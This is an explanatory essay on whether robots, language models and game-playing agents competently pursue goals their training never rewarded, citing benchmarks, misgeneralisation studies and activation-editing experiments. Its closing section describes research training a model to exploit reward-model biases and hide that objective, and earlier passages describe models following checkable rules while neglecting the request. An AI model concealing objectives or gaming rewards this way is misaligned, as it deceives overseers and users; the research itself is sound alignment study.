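Developers can avoid the difficulties of language by giving the robot a picture of the finished result. In *Goal-VLA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an image generator draws that picture from the request. The system computes from the picture where the object should go, then passes that target to a controller that needs no training. If the robot fails, an engineer can check the picture to see whether the system had the right goal.

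*Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses no language. Its model receives the current camera view and a picture of the goal. One part of the model predicts a series of images leading from the first to the second, and another part produces the movements. The predicted images are close together in time for the next few moments and further apart towards the end, so the robot has detailed guidance for its next movement and a rough plan for the rest.

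The researchers tested a real robot on three tasks. After it had learned to write 200 English words on a whiteboard, they gave it pictures of new words to write. They also asked it to arrange new kinds of dessert on a plate, and to put a drink bottle into a cup holder after it had learned to insert metal parts into holes.

| Task | Act2Goal, trained goals | Act2Goal, new goals | π0.5 with goal pictures, trained goals | π0.5 with goal pictures, new goals |
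|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing words | 93% | 90% | 58% | 30% |
| Arranging desserts | 75% | 48% | 68% | 45% |
| Inserting an object | 45% | 30% | 25% | 8% |

Act2Goal wrote new words almost as well as trained ones. The new words combined familiar letters, so the robot had already practised most of the movements. How it planned also mattered. The full method succeeded on 93% of new words with up to three letters and 88% of those with seven or more. A version that planned only a fixed distance ahead succeeded on 60% of the short words and none of the long ones. That version also succeeded on only 10% of the long words it had trained on, so it struggled with long words even when they were familiar.

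π0.5 received the same kind of picture, after the researchers had retrained it to use pictures as goals, but its success rate on new words was about half its rate on trained ones. A clear description of the goal is therefore not enough by itself. The picture contains all the information the robot needs, but the network still has to work out which movements will produce it.

Drawing an unfamiliar pattern was much harder for the robot in AgiBot's *Act2Goal* (2026) than writing an unfamiliar word, although a picture specified the pattern just as precisely. Its first attempts at drawing were poor. According to the project page, it needed 27 minutes of practice to learn to draw a cross and 20 minutes to learn to draw a paper clip. Practising for 17 minutes also raised its success rate at placing a bottle accurately in a cup holder from 30% to 90%. This practice used a form of hindsight relabelling,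 so the later results don't show how well the robot pursues a goal it was never rewarded for. Zhou, Chen and colleagues say the method can't teach a skill the robot has no basis for, such as closing a zip without any related experience.

A picture, like a pair of coordinates, can specify only where things should end up, so it can't include an instruction to avoid spilling the drink on the way.

### The usual bottleneck

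When robots do use their instructions, the more common problem is carrying them out. The fine-tuned π0 usually reached for the right object and then failed to finish the task, and Act2Goal drew a cross badly even when given a picture of one. Much of this weakness has little to do with new goals, since robots also often fail at tasks they trained on. Similarly, SIMA 2 came close to human performance at handling objects in its training games but remained weak at combat, which needs fast, precise control.

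The main exception is a model trained on data in which the scene alone reveals the task. The LIBERO models could pick up the soup, but failed because they did so whatever the instruction. Understanding can also limit better models when an instruction requires common sense in a cluttered scene, or names a long task without giving the steps. π0.7 could carry out each stage of cooking a sweet potato, but needed someone to tell it the stages.

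## How well do language models pursue goals that post-training never rewarded?

A language model can list the stages of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer without post-training on that task, because its training text included recipes. This knowledge helps with unusual requests, but also makes it hard to tell whether a given request is new to the model.

A prompted language model fits the definition of a goal-conditioned agent. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the user's request is the goal:

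π(next token | text so far, request)

The same network writes a sonnet or a tax summary depending on the request. If it has access to tools, it can also act outside the conversation by generating tokens that form commands to run a search or a program.

Developers train these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of which shows people pursuing goals of almost every kind. The correct answer is always the token the writer actually used, so a crime novel provides examples of how to plan a robbery. By the strict definition, a language model may therefore have hardly any unrewarded goals.

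Post-training is the second stage of training, in which developers train the model on example answers and reward it for good ones. Google's FLAN paper showed in 2021 that fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions improves its performance on kinds of task left out of the fine-tuning. Companies rarely publish their post-training data, so it is hard to tell which goals were left out for today's commercial models. The clearest evidence comes from researchers who do the post-training themselves and know which goals they left out.

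### Rules the model never practised

Users often attach rules to a request, such as "answer in fewer than 100 words". A short program can check many of these rules, so developers can easily use them to train and test models. The most popular test, IFEval, has 25 types of rule, and many models score above 80% on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on these types, so they wrote 58 new ones for a test called IFBench, including "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences." Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

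The researchers then trained small models on the 25 old types and 29 others, none of which were among the 58 in the test. Each model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a program rewarded the answers that followed the rules.

| Model | 25 practised types | 58 new types |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, before this training | 81% | 26% |
| Tülu 3, after it | 92% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5, trained directly after pretraining | 88% | 54% |

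Training on some rules clearly helped models follow others, but a large gap remained. Part of the gap is due to difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately made the new rules challenging. We can't tell how large that part is, because they don't report the score of a specialist trained on the 58 types, which we would need to calculate a normalised score.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by testing the same rules after different training. One rule limits an answer to a set number of sentences. Models trained on limits between 20 and 40 and tested on limits between 1 and 20 consistently did worse than models trained on the test range, even though only the number had changed. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better.

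The researchers also left whole categories of rules out of training. Leaving out rules about length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out those about capital letters or program-detectable formats barely changed it. The second result is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the score combines all the categories, so a large drop in one small category would hardly affect it.

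Improvement on practised goals was a poor guide to improvement on new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues started from the same model and compared two ways of training it with the same prompts and checking programs. One was the reward method described above, and the other used pairs of answers, one of which had followed every rule. The reward method scored 90% on practised types of rule and the pair method scored 80%, but on new types they scored 31% and 29%.

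Reasoning before answering may help more. When the researchers started from the pretrained network underlying Tülu 3 and had it reason in writing first, it scored 54% on new types, compared with 45% for Tülu 3, but did slightly worse on practised ones. They attribute the gain to the reasoning, but the two models also started from different points, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Following the rules and forgetting the question

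The trained models sometimes followed the rules but neglected the request. One model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, and its answer had to be long, use "interview" at least five times and include four other keywords. It repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never mentioned the price. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of how helpful a model's answers are, fell from 34 to 21 after the training.

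In the flower shop answer, the model competently pursued only half of the goal. The reward came from a program that counted words and couldn't check whether the question had been answered, so training made the model better at following rules and more likely to put them first. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward for answering the request well. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 32, but the score on new rules fell to 30%, only a few points higher than before this training.

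IFBench is becoming less useful for measuring skill at unrewarded goals. IFBench published its 29 training rules with the programs that check them, and *LIFT* (2026) notes that these programs can serve directly as rewards. IFBench also published the programs for its 58 test rules, so a model released since then may have been trained on any of these rules.

### Two skills in one problem

Suppose we reward a model for removing the vowels from a word and, separately, for spelling a word backwards, but never for doing both. We can then test whether it can combine the skills by asking it to do both to "planet", which should give "tnlp".

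In mathematics, language models have often done poorly on goals that post-training never rewarded. *OMEGA* (2025) tests models separately on harder versions of familiar problems, problems that combine familiar skills, and problems that need a new strategy. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one of them, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. The exceptions were skills that were conceptually close and that the model had practised thoroughly.

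Researchers disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that it can, provided the model already has the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with theirs, using chains of algebra exercises in which each answer feeds into the next. When the fine-tuning examples included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning then greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, the same reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

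A likely reason is that reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. A typical method has the model write 16 answers to a problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If the model has a 10% chance of combining the skills correctly, at least one of the 16 answers will succeed about 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, this falls to about 1.6%, so in nearly every group all the answers fail and the model learns nothing. The two papers may therefore report different results only because one started with a model that sometimes combined the skills correctly and the other with a model that almost never did.

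Once a model has practised some combinations, it gets better at longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one is needed to solve the next. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train some models on the original problems and others with joined pairs, then tested both groups on chains of three.

| Parameters | Original problems: score on chains of three | Joined pairs: score on chains of three |
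|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Models that had never practised combinations still solved between 40% and 70% of the chains. Their lower scores may reflect less reliable work on each link rather than trouble combining links. If the three links fail independently, a score of 46% corresponds to getting each link right 77% of the time, and 74% corresponds to 90%. Training on pairs also improved the models' performance on ordinary mathematics tests, so some of the improvement on chains probably came from solving each link more reliably.

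*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on those skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks. A developer who wants an agent to search a database and then update a calendar should therefore reward it for completing the whole task.

The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Two solutions with a target of 24 are:

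(8 − 2) × (3 + 1)

2 × (9 + (8 − 5))

After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with and used new arrangements of brackets. They learned balanced solutions like the upper one before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in the lower one. This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it must write "2 × (9 +" before the part that makes those numbers the right choice.

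### When familiar strategies don't work

A model can need a new strategy even when the question looks familiar. For example, a model asked to count the shortest routes between opposite corners of a street grid can list all six if the grid is two blocks by two. A grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 such routes, so the model needs a formula. Rewarding it for careful lists doesn't bring it closer to the formula, and may strengthen a habit of listing that gets in the way.

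On *OMEGA*'s problems of this kind, reinforcement learning raised scores on the practised problems but left accuracy on the new ones near zero in most settings. This result shows what a particular course of training added to models from 2025, and it doesn't set a limit on what language models can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Post-training couldn't have rewarded the model for a proof that didn't yet exist, though OpenAI may well have rewarded it for many other proofs.

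### Having a skill and using it

All these tests infer a model's competence from its success, but a model can fail at a task that it has the skills to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

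GD = (actual − random) / (best achievable with the model's measured capabilities − random)

"Actual" is the model's average performance on the task, and "random" is what it would get by acting at random. A GD of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it did badly.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks. It isn't given their heights, but it can measure each block any number of times. Each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so averaging repeated measurements gives a more accurate estimate. A 7 cm block appears taller than an 8 cm block about 17% of the time when each is measured once, but only about 0.2% of the time when nine measurements of each are averaged.

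The researchers estimated the model's ability by repeatedly asking it only for the height of a single block and recording its error. They then simulated building towers from the two blocks that would look tallest with errors of that size. The average height of these towers is the best the model could achieve if it measured as carefully in the full task as it did when only measuring.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm tall. A random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes 17 cm. In this invented example, model A measures well and model B badly:

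| | Actual tower | Achievable with its own skill | GD | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.2 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A builds the taller tower, but model B makes full use of what it can do. If the specialist always finds the best pair, the normalised score is the product of two factors:

normalised score = GD × (achievable − random) / (specialist − random)

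For model A this is 0.67 × 0.9, and for model B it is 1 × 0.5. Better training in measurement would help model B a lot, but model A's main problem is that it doesn't use the skill it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. It then built a worse tower than it could have.

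In another task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. The environment sometimes changed the model's actions at random or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built their chosen towers about as well as when they only had to build. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but no better than the others at the full task.

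The most goal-directed models on one task also tended to be the most goal-directed on the others, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the task. Longer conversations didn't explain why the models measured less. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

A model with a low GD may still have been pursuing the goal it was given. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, a model that stops measuring early is also pursuing a goal that training did reward. The measure also assumes that the model understands how the steps fit together. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always did, though some needed a hint that their first idea for dividing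 the blocks might not be the best.

These results are now old, and they leave out models that reason at length before acting, because the ones the researchers tried often made up the environment's replies. The tests also cover only goals stated in the prompt, so they don't show how hard a model would work for a goal it had acquired in training, such as the undisclosed goals that some researchers have trained into models. Still, the distinction matters for any unrewarded goal, because a model with every skill the goal requires could still pursue it half-heartedly, and its score alone wouldn't show whether it lacked skill or effort.

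### Games that don't state a goal

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, the model has to work out the goal for itself. At each step it receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves. It gets no rules, no stated goal and no reward for getting closer (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to try things, guess what counts as success, and revise its guess as the grid changes. People with no instructions solved all 135 games.

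The scores are not success rates. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) explains that each completed level earns

(human moves / model's moves)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human is the second best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human therefore scores 25% on that level. ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many moves as the human, which means that a completed level would earn at least 4%.

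When the games came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported a highest score of 0.37%, while Zeng and colleagues put it at 0.51%. A completed level scores at least 4%, so even by the higher figure, the best model completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. The models mostly failed to complete levels, rather than completing them slowly, but we can't tell from the score whether they guessed the wrong goal or couldn't reach the right one.

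Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model that completed every level with about 26% more moves than the human would get the same score.

ARC Prize obtained the 62.7% with its Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. This harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

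The same network took both tests, so the 37-point difference has little to do with which goals training had rewarded. Memory seems to have been the main obstacle. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, well above its best result with the Standard harness. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

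Harnesses can also contribute skill. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13% without the harness. ARC Prize hasn't verified these results, and the researchers reran games that went badly and kept the better score. In an earlier test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-designed harness scored 97% on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

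By November 2026, the best models on ARC Prize's list were GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. The harness isn't listed, but the list's GPT-6 score matches the Provider Adapter result, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

Smaller models on the same list are still very weak at the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores under 3% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but 97% on ARC-AGI-1 and 82% on ARC-AGI-2. In those two earlier tests, the model sees examples of a pattern and applies it to a new case. A model can evidently be good at applying an unfamiliar rule without being good at finding out what to aim for.

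Astra's approach resembled planning with a world model, which needs no practice with the particular goal. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels.

### What the model may have practised

Nobody outside the companies knows how new these games were to the models that solved them. ARC Prize scores models on games it doesn't release publicly, but the format has been public since March 2026, so developers can write as many similar games as they like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after that date and hasn't explained why it did so much better than its predecessors. Anthropic could have rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules in similar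 puzzles without using the test games. Post-training would then have rewarded the general skill of finding hidden goals in coloured grids, even if it never rewarded the specific goals in the test.

Witness, a private set of puzzle games, is a partial check. Opus 5 scored about the same on Witness as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but his games can't show what data Anthropic used.

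Even a perfect score on games this new would not show how well models pursue unrewarded goals elsewhere. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports ARC Prize's caution that its puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same position always has the same result, and each level ends when the model succeeds. A model pursuing its own goal over weeks would get no such confirmation that it had understood the goal or was making progress towards it.

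## How capable is a game-playing network when it pursues something other than its training goal?

In most of the experiments so far, someone gave the agent its new goal as coordinates, an instruction, a picture or a reward function. Many game-playing networks have no such input, so the goal they pursue depends on their trained weights. Sometimes that goal differs from the one the developers intended, and researchers can see how skilfully the network pursues it. They can also change the goal by editing the network's internal calculations, then check whether the network is still skilful. This is easier to study in game-playing networks than in language models with hidden objectives, because the researchers know every reward the network received.

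### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

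Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent misses the coin but still reaches the end of the level, which shows that it has kept its skill. When capability fails, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

The success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent is ignoring the coin, because such an agent will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. If so, it got almost all of its coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that their agents missed the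 real one less often than this calculation predicted, so the agents may have been slightly drawn to it.

In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every training level, so running to the end earned the reward each time the agent succeeded. Strictly speaking, training therefore rewarded reaching the end, although nobody intended it to, and the agent practised this for 200 million steps. The result shows that an agent can keep its skill when two goals that always coincided in training no longer do, but not how skilful it would be at a goal that had never coincided with reward.

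Developers can separate the two goals by varying the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found that putting it in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level later collected them anywhere. Coins further left were new targets for that agent but not hard to reach, since it had to cross that part of the level anyway.

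### Through the wall, and too many keys

Some of Langosco and colleagues' other tests come closer to an unrewarded goal. In one, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. Training had never rewarded it for going beyond the wall, but it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. This needed no new skill, because the agent only had to continue as before.

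In the same test, the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions, did not behave as the critic's values would suggest. The critic, which estimates the value of each state during training, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by those values would have stayed there. The two parts evidently did not use the same stored goal.

In a maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there, although training had never rewarded it for reaching a gem. It still navigated well but occasionally got stuck in a corner.

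Another game rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. Picking up a key had never earned a reward directly, but training had reinforced it because it regularly led to one.

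This agent was also sometimes bad at pursuing its unintended goal of collecting keys. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them, even though it already had them.

### Choosing between crosses and rings

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested such preferences much more systematically. Their agents see an image of an eight-by-eight maze containing an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The episode also ends if the agent hasn't reached the object after 200 steps.

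The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, 96 on one object followed by another, and 190 with a second object in the maze that gave no reward. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, drawn from 24 combinations of four colours and six shapes. One colour and two shapes had never belonged to a training goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

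Training had done nothing to make choices between these objects consistent, so the agents could have behaved erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, in the same way that chess players have ratings. The probability that the agent picks object A over object B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 200-point lead for object A, for example, means the agent picks it about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

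The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues' agent had instead favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Which part of a goal a network learns can evidently depend on the shapes and colours it sees and on how it processes images.

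Agents also kept earlier goals after later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. No blue diamond appeared in the second stage, so training never penalised the agent for pursuing one. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. A likely reason is that heading for anything red already earned the reward.

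### Predicting a preference from its history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a small model of how preferences change during training. Each object has a value v, the sum of a contribution from its colour and one from its shape. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed level, 1/τ, and changes the value of every other object according to how similar the network finds it. If training has time to settle, the result for any object B is

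new v(B) = old v(B) + (1/τ − old v(goal)) × similarity(B, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

A second stage applies the same rule, starting from the final values from the first stage. If the second goal isn't similar to blue diamonds, their value hardly changes, so the old preference persists.

The model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. It predicts the preferred object correctly about 88% of the time. A version that uses only the last stage of training is correct 77% of the time. One that includes both stages but ignores their order is correct 87% of the time, so order seems to matter much less than whether the agent trained on a goal at all.

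### Preferring an object without reaching it

Accurate predictions of choice don't show that the agents were competent, because an agent could consistently prefer A to B and still seldom reach either. Brown and Young don't report how often agents reached neither object overall, but their scores give some indication. They treat "neither" as a third competitor with a score of zero, so an object with a negative score loses to it. The average scores were negative, and they conclude that agents typically don't pursue most objects. Agents trained on more varied colours and shapes pursued more of them.

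We can get a rough estimate of the rate from the fitted model, in which the probability of each outcome is proportional to e^v, with v = 0 for "neither". Consider an agent trained only on red crosses. With the published value of τ, 0.698, the red cross ends up with a value of 1/0.698, or 1.43, after starting at −1.38. The green cross starts at −1.06, and its similarity to the red cross is 8.42, compared with 12.57 for the red cross and itself. Its new value is therefore

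−1.06 + (1.43 + 1.38) × 8.42 / 12.57 = 0.83

The same calculation gives −1.34 for a red ring and −2.20 for a blue ring. The model then predicts these results:

| Objects in the maze | Reaches the first | Reaches the second | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross (trained) and blue ring | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Green cross and blue ring | 67% | 3% | 29% |
| Red ring and blue ring | 19% | 8% | 73% |

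In the last row, the agent prefers the red ring by more than two to one, so it would show a clear preference in a test of choice. But in nearly three quarters of episodes, it reaches neither ring. The agent does much better with the green cross, which it reaches almost as often as the object it trained on. These are only estimates, and the model's predicted probabilities are typically off by about 20 percentage points.

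Even an exact figure for "neither" would reflect more than the agent's skill. Training put the goal in random places, so the agent had learned to find its way to any part of a maze. If it fails to reach a blue ring, it most likely isn't pursuing the ring. An agent that wanders for 200 steps may also hit an object by accident. To measure competence, we would need to know how direct the agent's routes are when it heads for an untrained object.

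Brown and Young tested only one kind of network on one kind of maze, and they trained each agent only once. Within those limits, their results suggest that an agent can use its skill to pursue any object that its network treats as similar to a trained goal. They provide little evidence about how well an agent would pursue an object that it valued for some unrelated reason, because training gave the agents no such values.

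### Moving the cheese inside the network

Editing a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between input and output, can give it a goal it was never rewarded for pursuing. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

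When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict where it would go with 82% accuracy from three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The network was also more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the path to it was just as long.

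About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 grids, each of which works like a map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers set a single activation in one grid to a high value, at a position corresponding to another square. Without any further training, the agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

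They measured success by the probability of each correct step on the direct route to the chosen square, averaged by multiplication:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 grids. An agent that picked among its five actions at random would score 0.2. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

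These scores differ from success rates and can make retargeting look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent on a 20-step route takes the correct step with probability 0.98 everywhere except at one fork, where the probability is 0.01. It scores 0.78 but completes the direct route less than 1% of the time. A low score can also understate reliability, because an agent that takes a wrong step may correct it and still reach the goal.

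Success depended heavily on the location of the chosen square. It fell as the square got further from the path between the start and the top right corner, and it was lower in larger mazes. The edit raised the score for squares at every distance, compared with the unedited network. When the edit failed, the agent often went to the top right instead.

The edited goal had to compete with the network's older tendency to go to the corner. Distance from an old route should have mattered much less if the network had the "goal-slot" that Carlsmith describes and doubts, with a separate mechanism for pursuing whatever goal the slot contains. The failures show that the edit didn't fully replace the old goal. They aren't evidence of lost skill, because an agent that goes to the corner is still finding its way through the maze.

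Other edits also suggest that the network's goals are entangled. Mini and colleagues recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time didn't make the agent more likely to do so. The reverse was true of a similar edit for the top right corner, where adding the change made the agent more likely to go to the corner but subtracting it had no effect. The researchers could also combine the two edits that worked, weakening the cheese goal and strengthening the corner goal at once.

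Even a complete success would have been limited evidence about unrewarded goals, because the kind of goal was familiar. The network had been trained to go to cheese, and the edit made it act as if there were cheese somewhere else, though many of the squares it was directed to were new destinations.

### Sending a box the long way round

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited a network's plan without changing its goal. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make a level impossible. A network that only repeated familiar movements would probably fail if forced onto a different route.

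Bush and colleagues could read a plan from the agent's activations, although nobody had given it a world model or a planning procedure. For each square, a simple classifier could predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

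The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to make the agent take the long one. The edit marked squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and gave the first square of the long route a new direction. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent also solved the level. They tried this on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and edited each of the network's three layers in turn.

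| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way and solves the level | Agent pushes a box the long way and solves the level |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 56% |
| Second | 90% | 73% |
| Third | 99% | 81% |

Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28–34% of levels for the walking route and 4–32% for the box route. Disturbing the short route may therefore be enough to make the agent take the other route in some levels, but it can't account for most of the successes.

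These results are good evidence that the agent's skill doesn't depend on following its usual route. After an edit to the third layer, it nearly always took the longer route and still pushed all four boxes onto their targets. Rerouting a box was less reliable, perhaps because it required a series of unusual pushes as well as an unusual walk.

But the boxes still had to end up on the same targets, so the agent was pursuing its trained goal by a different route. Making it push a box onto an ordinary floor square and leave it there would test goal swapping more directly. The agent appears to plan backward from the targets, so an edit that made a floor square look like a target might redirect the whole search.

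## Do language models act on parts of a hidden objective that were never reinforced?

To study language models in the same controlled way as game-playing networks, some researchers give a model a hidden objective, a goal it doesn't disclose. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Because they choose both the objective and the training data, they can leave part of the objective out of training and test whether the model acts on that part anyway.

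### Chocolate in the onion soup

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, and four teams then investigated it. A reward model is a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions as the reward in post-training. Some of those predictions are systematically wrong, so a model can get high scores with answers nobody wants.

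Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku to predict the text of generated documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a penalty for health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. They then used imitation and reinforcement learning to train the model on answers that exploited the biases, and taught it not to reveal its objective. They held out five biases from this later training, so the model had read about those five but training had never rewarded it for exploiting them.

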